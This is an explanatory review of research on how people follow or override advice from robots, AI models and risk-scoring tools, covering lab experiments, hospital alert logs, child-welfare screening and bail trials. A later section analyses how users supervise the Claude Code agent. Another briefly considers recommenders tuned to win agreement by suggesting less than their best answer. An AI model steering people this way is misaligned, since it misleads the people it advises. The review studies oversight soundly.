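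Participants who saw readings from three sensors or a confidence level caught more of the robot's errors and also rejected less of its good advice. Their sensitivity to whether the advice was right had improved, not just their willingness to override it. Readings from two sensors produced neither improvement. The broken camera reported no gunmen whether or not there were any, so its reading couldn't reveal an error. The microphone's reading could, because it sometimes picked up a suspicious conversation in a building that the camera had cleared. The confidence level also helped reveal errors because it fell when the robot's observations conflicted.

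The comparison has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence versions only after the two-sensor version had failed, so they recruited those groups later. They also excluded 18 of 220 participants for incomplete data, all of them from groups that received explanations. If the least careful people dropped out when they had more to read, these groups would look better than they should, but that would not explain why the two-sensor group did so badly.

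When the robot was always right, every override was a mistake, and extra information made no measurable difference. Stating a confidence level may have made participants slightly less likely to follow the robot's correct advice. They followed 87.8% of its recommendations when it stated a confidence level and 93.4% when it gave only a verdict, though the gap could be due to chance.

### What higher trust meant

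When the faulty robot stated its confidence, participants' trust in its ability rose from 4.3 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale, about as high as their trust in the perfect robot. This looks like overtrust. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who learned in advance why an automated aid might fail came to trust it more, even though it was unreliable. A general warning can lead people to excuse later errors without helping them spot those errors.

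Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), analysed the decisions of 105 people who had worked with the faulty scout robot. By the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with how many correct decisions people made, but at only 0.28 with how often they followed the robot. Trust was highest among people who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one. They seem to have trusted the robot because they knew when to ignore it. These are only correlations, though, and doing well in the game may also have put people in a generous mood.

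People's sense of how well they understood the robot was less informative. Those who saw a confidence level felt they understood the robot's decision-making about as well as those who saw three sensor readings, even though a percentage does not show how the robot reached its decision, and nobody could have used it to work out that the camera needed repair.

### Adding more levels

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants manage several unmanned vehicles. An AI agent recommended a best plan and a backup for each mission. Every participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so participants needed to accept its correct plans and reject the others.

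As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the system more and rated it as more usable. Their workload and response times didn't rise, although a common worry is that giving operators more to read will increase both. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which describes tests of two interfaces that follow Chen and colleagues' model, also reports better team performance and better-calibrated trust.

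Bhaskara's review of five such studies, including the one by Mercado and colleagues, found that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance. However, performance fell in two experiments by Wright and colleagues when they added still more information. Information about uncertainty had inconsistent effects on attitudes. It raised trust in Mercado and colleagues' study but not in one by Selkowitz and colleagues, and it lowered usability ratings in one by Stowers and colleagues.

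Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm people. That is plausible, but the scout experiment suggests that the content of the information also matters. The two-sensor explanation was not meaningfully longer than the three-sensor one, yet only the three-sensor one helped. To help, an explanation has to differ between cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong, and a study that varies only the number of levels can miss this.

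### Reasons that people cannot check

Some explanations increase adherence without offering any evidence. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues used a computer simulation of an office in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room by an obviously bad route, circling some cubicles in a figure of eight. When an emergency then began, a crowd of animated people ran one way and the robot pointed the other. The participant could follow either or look for another way out.

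The robot's message opened with "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and about 60 people saw each version of it. The figure for a silent robot comes from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

| Reason in the message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| Invitation without a reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
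| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Nayyar and colleagues based the wording on a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to grant a request when it came with an empty reason. "Because I am a robot" is an empty reason because participants could already see that it was a robot. Nayyar and colleagues conclude that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow, but their data hardly support this. Most of the rise from 12% to 25% came with the plain invitation, and adding the empty reason raised the figure by only three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

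The claim about the closest exit doubled the rate at which participants followed the robot, compared with the plain invitation. Participants had just watched the robot get lost and couldn't check its claim, which was false because both exits were the same distance away. Following the robot wasn't a mistake, however, since either exit would do. The experiment therefore shows that a relevant-sounding assertion can easily change what people do, but it can't show whether an explanation helps them reject bad directions.

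In a follow-up, the researchers compared the short claim about the exit with a much longer message, in which the robot explained that it knew where the emergency was and could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. The longer message was no more persuasive (39% followed the robot, compared with 42% for the short claim), and it added about seven seconds to the evacuation, a delay that matters in an emergency.

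### Where a medicine time came from

*Who Should I Believe?*, the 2025 study behind the medicine example, tested the effect of information about where a robot's data came from. The researchers showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot called Furhat, filmed from the user's point of view. The user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot records it, then gives the four o'clock reminder that the user disputes.

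When the user questioned the time, one version of the robot only restated it. A more transparent version said that the entry had come from an iPad on the family sharing account, and that the latest schedule showed four o'clock. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. The sociable version greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured. Participants then imagined themselves as the user and chose what to do.

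Of the 176 people, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, one would have skipped the medicine, and nine gave another answer. Neither transparency nor sociability had a statistically significant effect on the choice. Transparency did change what people thought had happened, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the share of people with each belief who chose the robot's time.

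| Most likely reason for the mismatch | Less transparent robot | More transparent robot | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own error | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| Someone else changed the record | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| A fault in the robot or its settings | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| A clock change | 13% | 6% | 63% |

Of the people with the less transparent robot, 69% chose its time, compared with 59% of those with the more transparent one. Some difference is unsurprising, because transparency moved people away from the belief that went with following the robot and towards the belief that went with rejecting it. The researchers nevertheless conclude that people overtrusted the robot whether or not it was transparent.

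That drop is about what the change in beliefs would predict. If people with each belief had followed the robot at the rates in the table, whichever version they saw, the share choosing its time would have fallen from about 72% to 57%. With 88 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more, so it can't rule out a useful effect of transparency, and its results are in that direction. However, the beliefs may not have caused the choices, because participants chose a time before they explained the mismatch and may have picked an explanation that fit their choice.

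We also can't easily say who overtrusted the robot, because participants never learned from the video whether four or five o'clock was correct. A partner might have updated the schedule after a call from the doctor, or a child might have changed it while playing. Users who know that the entry came from the family account still can't tell which time is right, but they know whom to ask. At home, the most sensible response might be to check before taking anything, and asking participants to choose between two times mostly hides this benefit of knowing the source.

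Trust ratings didn't differ measurably between the versions. The researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently with a robot in the room or when the medicine is their own.

### Why following a good AI looks like good judgement

In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, a language model. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right about exactly 75% of them.

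One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw two separate verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the technical details. The remaining two groups saw the same displays with a written explanation for each verdict.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
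| With an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With both | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The share of correct decisions, which the researchers call "appropriate reliance", rose with each addition to the display. But participants with the fullest display caught fewer of the AI's errors than those who saw only a verdict. They did better overall because they followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right.

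If people follow an AI 10 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy changes by 10 × (2 × the AI's accuracy − 1) points. They would gain five points with an AI that is right 75% of the time, and 2.5 points with the agent in Mercado and colleagues' task, which was right on five missions in eight. They would gain nothing with an AI that is right half the time.

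With the fullest display, participants followed 9.6 percentage points more of the correct advice and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice than with the simplest. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the first change raised their overall score by 7.2 points and the second lowered it by 2.1, for a net gain of 5.1. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, the same changes would have lowered their score by about four points. Even with the fullest display, participants scored below the 75% they would have got by always following the AI.

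Across all four groups, participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The extra information did little to improve that ability.

Showing people the separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details made them less critical when the two verdicts agreed. Adherence to correct advice rose from 71% to 80%, but overrides of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25%. Showing the verdicts changed almost nothing when they disagreed, although the researchers had predicted that people would become more cautious.

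The experiment kept the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Participants couldn't know this because they never learned whether their own answers were right. Outside an experiment, two assessments that agree are often more reliable, so it is reasonable to take agreement as a good sign, but doing so is risky when the assessments share a weakness. Here, both verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* also took agreement as confirmation when one of their AIs repeated a wrong answer.

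The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict implies about the AI's reliability. This would help only if the AI makes more errors when the verdicts conflict. Even participants who couldn't see the separate verdicts overrode more of the wrong advice when those verdicts conflicted. This is weak evidence that conflicts go with errors people can spot, because there were only eight wrong listings with conflicting verdicts and eight without.

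### The dispute over explanations

Studies of on-screen advice appear to conflict on whether explanations reduce overreliance, or accepting an AI's wrong answers. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of catching a mistake, so explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking easy enough. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify.

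These findings are compatible because the explanations differed in how easy they were to check. People can check a proposed route through a maze by looking for places where it runs into a wall, which takes far less work than finding a route. Assessing an argument for an answer to a law school admission question can be as hard as answering the question, which makes it tempting to accept a fluent argument without checking it.

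The used-car explanations were similar to the law school ones. The language model wrote an argument for each of its verdicts, including the wrong ones, and readers had no quick way to check it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* draws on Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify an answer. It also cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which seeing how a model had reached its prediction made people less likely to notice large errors. Participants may have focused on the model instead of the case they were judging.

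In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model supplied sources. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer, and they can open the sources themselves.

People may also need to be able to act on the information. In 2025, Furby and colleagues tested a model that first identified simple features of a case and then used them to make a prediction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that seeing these features made people agree with the model more but did not make them more accurate. Their agreement reflected how well the model performed only when they could correct the features. For the medicine robot, this would mean letting the user change "4 pm" to "5 pm" after reading the label and see whether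 the recommendation changed.

### Confidence displays

A confidence level spares people from assessing an argument, but it helps them override wrong advice only if it is lower when the system is wrong. The faulty scout's confidence was lower when it was wrong because its sensors contradicted each other when the camera failed. If the microphone had also been broken, the robot might have reported high confidence in wrong advice.

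Low confidence also isn't always a reason to override. Suppose the birdwatcher's AI accurately reports 90% confidence on 50 photographs, where it is right on 45, and 60% confidence on the other 50, where it is right on 30. If she rejected all the advice given with 60% confidence, her score would fall from 75 to 65, because most of that advice is right. She should override that advice only where her own chance of being right is above 60%.

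The calculation changes when one mistake is much worse than the other. If the scout is 67% sure that a building is safe, there is a one in three chance of danger. Putting on protective gear takes about a minute, while a death means searching the town again. The gear would usually turn out to be unnecessary, and a researcher would then score wearing it as a detrimental override. It would still be the better choice, which a count of right and wrong decisions doesn't capture.

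People infer a language model's confidence from the way its answer reads. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match each model's own estimate of its confidence, so that strong and weak answers read differently, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The used-car explanations did not produce this kind of improvement.

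### Making people think first

Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, keeps the information the same but designs the interface so that people have to engage with a decision before they can rely on the system. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions, in which people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, wait for its answer, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people liked them less and tended to give the most effective designs the worst ratings. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

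A sequential protocol also asks people to decide before they see the recommendation, so using one to measure deference may reduce it. The benefit of deciding first may be limited, though, because it didn't make people in the re-arrest experiment better at recognising when the algorithm was wrong.

Extra time alone doesn't give people the evidence they lack either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants had to look at each of the 16 car listings for at least 20 seconds, or more than five minutes in total. They still followed about 61% of the wrong advice. The study had no group without the delay, so it can't show whether people would have followed more of the wrong advice without it.

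More recent work tries to focus people's effort on the points where their reasoning differs from the AI's. In 2025, Buçinca and colleagues tested *contrastive explanations*, which predict the answer a person is likely to give and explain why the AI chose a different one. Compared with ordinary explanations, these improved people's ability to make similar decisions on their own, without reducing their accuracy while they had the AI's help. This doesn't by itself show that people reject more wrong advice, but it could help them do so later, because someone who knows more about a task can better check a recommendation. For example, if a medicine robot's record shows four and the user probably remembers five, the robot could explain that the prescription changed last week. The user could then check the new label.

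## Field evidence: override records and randomised trials

In an experiment, researchers choose the cases and usually know the right answers. At work, people receive recommendations while making real decisions about patients, families or defendants, and the only record may be a few lines in a database. Such records can cover thousands of decisions by experienced people, which few experiments can match. But organisations rarely keep them to measure reliance, so researchers have to work out afterwards who overrode which recommendations.

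### Reconstructing an override from a log

A useful log contains the recommendation shown, the action taken, the time between them and any reason the person entered. Hospital prescribing software often records all four. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that combining it with another medicine the patient takes could cause bleeding. The doctor can cancel the order or keep it, and may have to give a reason for keeping it.

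| Time to respond | Action | Reason entered | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Kept the order | "Other" | The doctor closed the warning without reading it |
| 25 seconds | Kept the order | "Has taken both for years" | The doctor read the warning and disagreed |
| 10 seconds | Kept the order | "Will monitor" | The doctor accepted the risk was real and ordered blood tests |
| 8 seconds | Cancelled the order | None | The doctor entered the same order again three minutes later |

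A simple count gives three overrides and one case of adherence. The number of overrides is correct, but the count wrongly includes the first doctor, who never took in the warning, and misses the fourth, who went against it by a route that the count did not cover.

Response times can help identify warnings that doctors closed too quickly to have read, but no cut-off is perfect, because a doctor who sees the same warning every day may recognise it in a second. The reasons doctors give for overriding warnings are also unreliable if they pick whichever option closes the window fastest.

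Even an accurate override rate can't show whether the users or the system erred. Suppose two hospitals each record 100 warnings and 90 overrides. At the first, ten warnings concern a real danger, and the doctors follow only those ten. These doctors make no mistakes, but their software warns far too often. At the second, 50 warnings concern a real danger, and the doctors override 45 of them along with 45 of the other 50. These doctors override warnings at the same rate whether or not the danger is real.

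To tell these hospitals apart, someone has to judge whether each override was appropriate, for example by reading the patient's record afterwards. Reviewers also need to examine the warnings that doctors followed, and to report what share of the dangerous orders went through. If two warnings in 100 matter, a doctor who overrides all 100 is right 98% of the time but misses both dangers. Ideally, reviewers would not know how the patient fared, since a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

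### Alert fatigue

Doctors in many hospitals override most of the medication warnings they see. One common explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people who receive many unhelpful warnings pay less attention to all of them, including the important ones.

This can happen in two ways. A doctor may receive more warnings than there is time to read, and nobody can tell a good warning from a bad one without reading it. In signal detection terms, this lowers the doctor's sensitivity. Or the doctor may read the warnings but learn that they are usually wrong, and so demand stronger evidence before following one. This shifts the doctor's criterion, and it may be a sensible response to poor software. Cutting the number of warnings would help with the first problem, but it would help with the second only if a larger share of the warnings left mattered.

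Override logs can hint at fatigue. Doctors might override the same type of warning more often late in a shift, or after a run of useless warnings. But busy shifts may also bring different patients, for whom more overrides are appropriate. A hospital could get a clearer answer by switching off the least useful warnings on randomly chosen wards and checking whether doctors there follow more of the serious ones.

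Some systems make overriding harder in order to prevent careless overrides. A child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania did this with its most urgent recommendations, and a software fault then showed how staff responded when the recommendations were wrong.

### A screening tool that displayed the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will later be removed from the home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

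The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from faulty data because some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. A family with a long history could therefore appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers plant such errors in real child-protection cases.

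The analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that workers were legally required to investigate. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but their choice of reports changed. Among reports whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers investigated 66% of the reports that displayed a mandatory label, which means they overrode about a third of these labels even though they needed approval to override one. When the label was wrong, they still investigated 57%. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't give the figure for correct labels, but it is probably about 71%, because workers investigated reports that deserved the label at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw. Workers overrode 43% of wrong labels and probably about 29% of correct ones, so they could tell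 the two apart to some extent.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. This makes sense given the fault, because the workers had heard the call and could open the family's records themselves, so a low score beside a long history would have looked odd. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people trained with the tool would do as well.

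In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the recalculated score, but even a correctly calculated score can be a poor prediction. Some scores also changed because the agency's information about the adults in a case developed over time, not because of the fault. If an investigation found new information that raised the recalculated score, the decision to investigate would look wiser than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the zeros, which seems likely, but the changes could still make the workers look somewhat more discerning than they were.

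The researchers also found that, within the same band of displayed scores, families whose score should have been higher received services after more than half of investigations, compared with 15% for the rest. This supports the view that workers had recognised real problems, but the comparison covers only the families they chose to investigate.

### Who overrides, and who is affected

Overrides are rarely spread evenly across workers or cases. In 2022, Sun and colleagues published a large field experiment in warehouses where an algorithm told workers how to do their tasks. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri report in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that the experiment showed that a worker's experience and the features of the task predict when the worker will depart from the instructions. Experienced workers sometimes overrode poor instructions using practical knowledge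 that the algorithm lacked.

Predictable overrides can help improve a system. When many experienced packers reject the same kind of instruction, for instance, the algorithm may be missing something about the items or the boxes. But workers can also be consistently wrong if they share an outdated habit.

Judges' overrides can make an even-handed rule less fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky. The racial gap in detention there grew after judges began to receive risk scores, partly because judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the scores more closely. An average override rate for the whole state would not have shown either pattern.

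The hotline data did not show this problem. After the tool arrived, workers investigated more of the reports that qualified for a mandatory label for both black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. The rate also did not appear to depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was.

People may also accept errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly low. A single overreliance rate that combined both kinds of error would hide this difference.

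### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, may propose hundreds of small actions in a row. A person can supervise them by approving each action in advance or by watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people do each with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically.

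People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

Approving an agent's actions and interrupting it are partly substitutes, so people may do less of the first and more of the second. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 15 of every 100 turns. A new user refuses 9 bad actions when the agent asks permission and catches another 5 by interrupting, for a total of 14. An experienced user who has switched off most permission requests refuses 3 and catches 9 by interrupting, for a total of 12. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but catches fewer problems.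 A rising interruption rate therefore doesn't show that oversight has improved, or even that it has kept up.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users step in when something goes wrong and are better at telling when it has. The switch to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns. Going by the published rates, if the interruption rate within each kind of session never changed, people would have to interrupt roughly 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others to produce that rise. A gap that large seems unlikely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to differ from those who give up early.

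Many of the interruptions aren't overrides. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic's own model classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the person had enough help to continue alone. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow may agree with everything it has done. A more direct measure of overriding would be how often people refuse an action when the agent asks for permission, which neither headline rate measures.

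Anthropic, which sells the product, argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Experience with medication warnings gives this some support, since a person who has approved 200 harmless actions may well approve the next without reading it. But the data show only that people change how they supervise, and do not measure how many harmful actions they miss under either arrangement. Programming is also an unusually favourable case, as the company acknowledges, because people can test code before they use it. Someone supervising an agent that sends emails or moves money may have no chance to interrupt before the damage is done.

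### The outcome of the option not taken

A more basic limitation is that field records usually contain the outcome of only one option. If a hotline worker decides against an investigation, nobody visits the family to see whether it was needed. If a doctor cancels a drug, nobody learns whether it would have caused bleeding. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem* because people's decisions determine which cases are labelled right or wrong.

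In some American courts, for example, a judge deciding bail can release a defendant on a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return, or require *cash bail*, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released. Suppose software recommends cash bail for 100 defendants. The judge follows the recommendation for 60 and releases the other 40 on signature bonds. Of those 40, 8 commit a new crime and 32 do not.

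The judge's overrides appear to have been corrective 80% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the judge chose the right 40 people, because nobody observed what the other 60 would have done with a signature bond. The next table gives three possibilities. A recommendation counts as wrong if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

| Of the 60 given cash bail, how many would have stayed out of trouble | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden |
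|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 of 62 (52%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| 48 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 57 | 32 of 89 (36%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

The court records are identical in all three rows. In the first row, the judge is fairly good at recognising bad recommendations. In the second, the judge does no better than someone choosing at random which recommendations to override, and in the third, the judge does worse than that.

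Overrides that impose stricter terms are even harder to evaluate. If the software recommends a signature bond and the judge requires cash bail, nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, so even the share of these overrides that were corrective is unknown.

Researchers sometimes fill the gap by finding similar defendants whom the judge released. This works only if the records contain all the relevant information the judge had. For example, a judge may have good reason to treat a defendant with a steady job differently from one who has just lost his home, even if the database includes neither fact.

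### Showing a recommendation at random

A randomised trial can solve part of the problem. Researchers randomise whether the judge sees the recommendation, and the judge still decides whether to grant bail.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula combines the scores with other considerations and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. Court staff gave the assessment to the judge only if the case number was even, but they calculated it for every case, so the researchers also knew the recommendation in cases where the judge hadn't seen it.

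*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the same trial. The next table uses its counts.

| | Recommendation shown (948 cases) | Recommendation not shown (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 51.6% | 43.3% |
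| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.6% | 25.2% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, so showing it increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An ordinary log contains only the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, so the 75.5% could be mistaken for heavy deference.

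The same figures give a rough switch fraction without asking the judge for a first answer. Without seeing the recommendation, the judge would have disagreed with it in about 30.1% of cases. Seeing it reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about 19%. This is a net figure, so if the recommendation also pushed the judge away in some cases, the actual switch fraction would be higher.

As with the child-welfare tool, the overall total doesn't show the change. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendations, but the choice of cases matched the recommendations more closely when the judge could see them. The judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail and only about one in nine of those for a signature bond.

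To find out whether the recommendations led to better decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. The judge can release someone on a signature bond who then commits a new crime, or require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the first kind can be observed. But the trial used case numbers to assign defendants to the two groups more or less at random, so each group should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge releases more of these people on signature bonds in one group, that group must have fewer needless demands for cash bail.

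The counts that Imai and colleagues give for new crimes show how this works.

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 202 (21.3%) | 211 (22.4%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 503 (53.1%) | 494 (52.4%) |
| Cash bail, so behaviour on a signature bond is unknown | 243 (25.6%) | 238 (25.2%) |

When the judge saw the recommendation, signature bonds followed by a new crime were 1.1 percentage points less common. Signature bonds without a new crime were 0.7 points more common, so needless cash bail must have been 0.7 points less common. In total, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points. This simple comparison has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero or a small harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for differences between defendants and also find no significant change in the judge's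 mistakes, whether they look at new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates.

The trial identifies the change in the judge's error rate but not the rate itself. Without the recommendation, the rate could be anywhere from 23% of cases, if nearly everyone given cash bail would have committed a new crime, to 48%, if none of them would have. With the recommendation, both limits are about 1.7 points lower.

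Ben-Michael and colleagues also ask how the assessment would do if it made the decisions alone. The trial can only put limits on the answer, because a judge decided every case. The limits are narrowest when the judge and the assessment mostly agree. They show that the assessment alone would needlessly require cash bail more often than the judge does. For new violent crimes, it would also make more mistakes overall. The judge was therefore right not to copy the recommendations, whereas the birdwatcher would have scored higher by copying.

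The judge was not necessarily good at choosing which recommendations to reject. When Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at recommendations for cash bail and for signature bonds, they again found no clear improvement in the judge's decisions. The judge's overrides could have done better than always following the recommendations just because the assessment recommended cash bail too often, so any general leaning towards leniency would help.

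### What the trial leaves open

On even-numbered cases, the judge received the three scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, and the trial measured the combined effect of all of these. If decisions changed, the criminal history might have been the reason, and the judge might have reached the same conclusion without any recommendation. Separating the effect of the history from that of the recommendation would require a third group of cases in which the judge received only the history.

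The comparison also assumes that the recommendations in one case don't affect decisions in another. But the same judge handled cases with and without the assessment, and may have learned what it tends to recommend and applied that knowledge when it wasn't provided. Decisions in the two groups would then look more alike, and the trial would understate the assessment's influence. Imai and colleagues analyse only first arrests partly for this reason, and report evidence that earlier cases did not affect later ones. Randomising by judge or by courthouse would avoid the problem, but would require many more judges or courthouses.

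Researchers must also decide what counts as a good decision. If a defendant would commit a crime on a signature bond, cash bail counts as the correct decision, even if the defendant would pay it and commit the same crime. Imai and colleagues address this by imagining three groups of defendants: those who would offend only if released, those who would offend whatever the judge decides, and those who would never offend. A helpful recommendation should make the judge stricter with the first group and more lenient with the third.

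Nobody can see which group a defendant belongs to, so this analysis needs further assumptions. The strongest is that the records include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. The judge sometimes heard about defendants' jobs and families, which the records left out, so Imai and colleagues also test how much their results would change if the assumption failed. They find tentative signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. The data are preliminary. The wider gap in how the judge treated men and women could be an improvement or could be unfair, depending on whether the scores are equally accurate for both.

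How much weight to give each kind of mistake is also a value judgement. Adding them together treats a needless demand for cash bail as exactly as bad as a new crime. Someone who thinks one is much worse can give it more weight, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' method shows for which weights the data support one way of deciding over another.

Finally, the trial can show that the judge moved towards the recommendations on average, but not which individual decisions changed. In each case the judge either saw the recommendation or didn't, and nobody observes what the judge would have decided in the other condition, which is the same problem that affects the outcomes.

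### Algorithms for people who comply only some of the time

Designers usually build a recommendation system as if people will do what it recommends. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri instead treat partial compliance as part of the problem. In their model, a person has some action in mind already. When a recommendation arrives, the person switches to it with a certain probability, and otherwise carries on as planned. If that probability were always the same, the chance of seeing the recommended action would be:

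chance of the recommended action = chance of taking it anyway + (chance of not taking it anyway × probability of switching)

To estimate the probability of switching, researchers need records from times when the system gave no recommendation, because these show what people would have done anyway. Providing recommendations at random produces such records, and introducing the system gradually or having it break down could too. For the Dane County judge, 75.5 ≈ 69.9 + 30.1 × 0.19, where 0.19 is the switch fraction given earlier.

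The best action may therefore not be the best one to recommend. Suppose the best route for a delivery would save 100 minutes, but it looks so strange that only 30% of drivers would switch to it. A more familiar route would save 90 minutes, and 70% would switch. Drivers who ignore the advice save 50 minutes on their own. Recommending the best route would save an average of 65 minutes, while recommending the familiar one would save 78.

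This calculation is useful to a dispatcher, but acting on it can mislead the driver, who may think the system is offering its best answer. If a system is tuned to win agreement, people will also agree with it more often when it is wrong. The model can't account for this harm because it assumes that the algorithm has all the relevant information the person has. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri acknowledge that their model therefore can't represent people who contribute knowledge of their own. The hotline workers who had listened to the call and the experienced warehouse staff contributed such knowledge.

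McLaughlin and Sinchaisri apply their approach to data from a game in which 490 people planned charging stops for an electric car. Some received precise advice, such as how far to charge, and others received broad advice, such as to charge for the next two stretches of road. During the rounds with advice, "compliance" was 82% in the precise-advice group and 51% in the broad-advice group. After the advice stopped, it was 52% in the precise-advice group and 68% in the broad-advice group.

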